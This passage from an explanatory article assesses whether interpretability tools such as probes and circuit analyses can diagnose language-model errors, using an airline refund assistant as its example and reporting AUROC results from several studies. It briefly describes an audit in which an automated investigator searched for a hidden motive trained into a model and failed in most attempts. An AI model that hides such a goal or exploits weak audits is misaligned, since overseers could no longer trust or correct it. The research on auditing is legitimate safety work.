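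A probe helps with an unfamiliar failure only if it works on inputs unlike those used to fit it. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open-weight models write programs and then judge whether each was correct. The researchers ran the programs to check these verdicts and tested how well several signals predicted whether a verdict was right.

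One signal was the probability the model gave to its verdict, and another was an ordinary probe. A third came from a method in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). That method, which had worked well on unfamiliar language tasks, copies part of the activations from one case into another to find the part that controls the verdict, then fits a probe to that part alone.

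The table gives the AUROC for each signal. For the last column, the researchers fitted the probes to programming puzzles and tested them on practical tasks.

| Model and signal | Same programming language | New language | New kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, probability of its verdict | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, probe on the controlling part | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
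| gpt-oss-20b, probability of its verdict | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b, ordinary probe | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b, probe on the controlling part | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The more selective probe still worked well in a new language for Qwen, but not for gpt-oss. No signal was much use on the new kind of task. The practical tasks were harder to predict, since even probes fitted to them scored no more than 0.64.

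Probes for factual errors have similar trouble. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports scores of 0.39 to 0.66 when a probe fitted to one set of questions is tested on another, and 0.73 to 0.91 when it is fitted to several sets together. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) suspected that probes were picking up superficial clues such as answer length, so they designed training examples in which such clues wouldn't help. Their probes, fitted to a single set of trivia questions on small models, scored 0.68 to 0.74 on one new set and 0.57 to 0.68 on another.

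For refunds, even 0.73 would be a weak warning. Among 10,000 refunds, a typical signal of that quality could catch about 58 of the 100 wrong ones, but it would also flag about 2,475 correct ones. About one flagged refund in 44 would be wrong.

The pattern of warnings might be more useful than any single warning. Campos and colleagues found that their probes mainly recognised problems that the model judged unreliably, and were much worse at telling which of its verdicts on the same problem were wrong. If warnings clustered on two-currency bookings, the airline would know to test those bookings. If they didn't, that would be little evidence that the model handles such bookings reliably, because the probe may have had too few of them to learn from.

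### Explaining success but not failure

Even a good account of how a model gets answers right may not explain why it gets some wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* on circuits, the small groups of connected parts that researchers identify as doing a particular job. For example, GPT-2 small usually gives the right name when completing a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to", and researchers have identified a circuit for this job.

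Researchers test a circuit by disabling the rest of the network and checking whether the answers stay the same. In the main comparison, four circuits for this task matched 97.3 to 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 11.4 to 41.7% of its wrong ones. On most of the sentences the model got wrong, the circuits gave the right name, so an engineer who studied only the circuit would have missed the cause of most errors.

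The causes were partly in components that earlier researchers had left out. On a new set of 26,000 sentences, the model made 225 errors, just under 1%. Restoring some of the missing components raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on right answers by only 0.41 percentage points. An airline would need similar work, because an explanation of how its assistant handles the 99% of refunds it gets right could leave out the currency fault.

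### Diagnosis or assurance?

Researchers disagree about whether these tools will become practical enough to give people good grounds for relying on a model before it fails. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they saw only a small part of the model's computation. They think the approach could eventually help with safety audits but warn that their current method would probably miss important problems.

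Suppose a tool has a 25% chance of finding a deep fault if there is one, and never reports one that isn't there. If an engineer initially puts the chance of a deep fault at 50% and the tool finds nothing, that chance falls only to 43%. Finding nothing therefore gives little assurance, but the tool can still help with diagnosis by supplying a lead to test.

Supporters can point to progress since then. In a test described by Anthropic, an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. With the text descriptions, it succeeded 12 to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% using other tools. That is a large improvement, but the investigator still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

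Some sceptics question whether looking inside a model is worth the effort. Orgad and colleagues, cited by Aghzal and colleagues, argue that few findings in the field have led to better performance. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) finds that most of the advantage of probes in its tests came from a badly placed threshold in the model's answers, which could be corrected without internal access. For instance, a model that calls too many programs correct may only need a stricter threshold.

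A model's internals can still contain information that its answer doesn't. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when the model had given a wrong value, a probe recovered the correct one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. If engineers could recover $412 from the refund assistant's activations, they would have reason to look for a fault in how the assistant uses that result. They would still have to find out whether it got $412 by applying the rule.

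It is also uncertain whether these methods scale to leading models. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, most detailed analyses cover small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests, leaving a substantial gap between what has been studied and the reasoning of leading models. The work also takes expert time. Lindsey and colleagues say they can usually understand the overall picture in a diagram within one or two hours but need more time to confirm it. At that rate, studying ten wrong refunds would take 10 to 20 hours before any confirmation, and perhaps two or three of them would yield a useful explanation.

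### What users can get now

The refund customer can't run any of these tools, because the tools need access to the model's weights or activations. At most, the customer will probably see findings that the provider publishes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, describes several interpretability methods that Anthropic used to look for misbehaviour before release. A finding like the one about Russian replies could help a user recognise a known fault, but nobody at the provider is likely to examine a single $371 refund.

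Campos and colleagues report that some developers already use probes as a first check on models that takes little compute. No mainstream chatbot appears to show its users a warning based on a probe, and these studies didn't test whether such a warning would help people make better decisions.

An airline that runs an open-weight model has more options. Anthropic has released the code for its text descriptions, along with versions for several open models and a public demonstration. The airline could also fit a probe to its own refunds. Running the probe would take almost no extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway, but collecting examples would take a lot of work. Campos and colleagues fitted their ordinary probe to 512 cases of each outcome. At a 1% error rate, the airline would have to check about 51,000 refunds to find 512 wrong ones.
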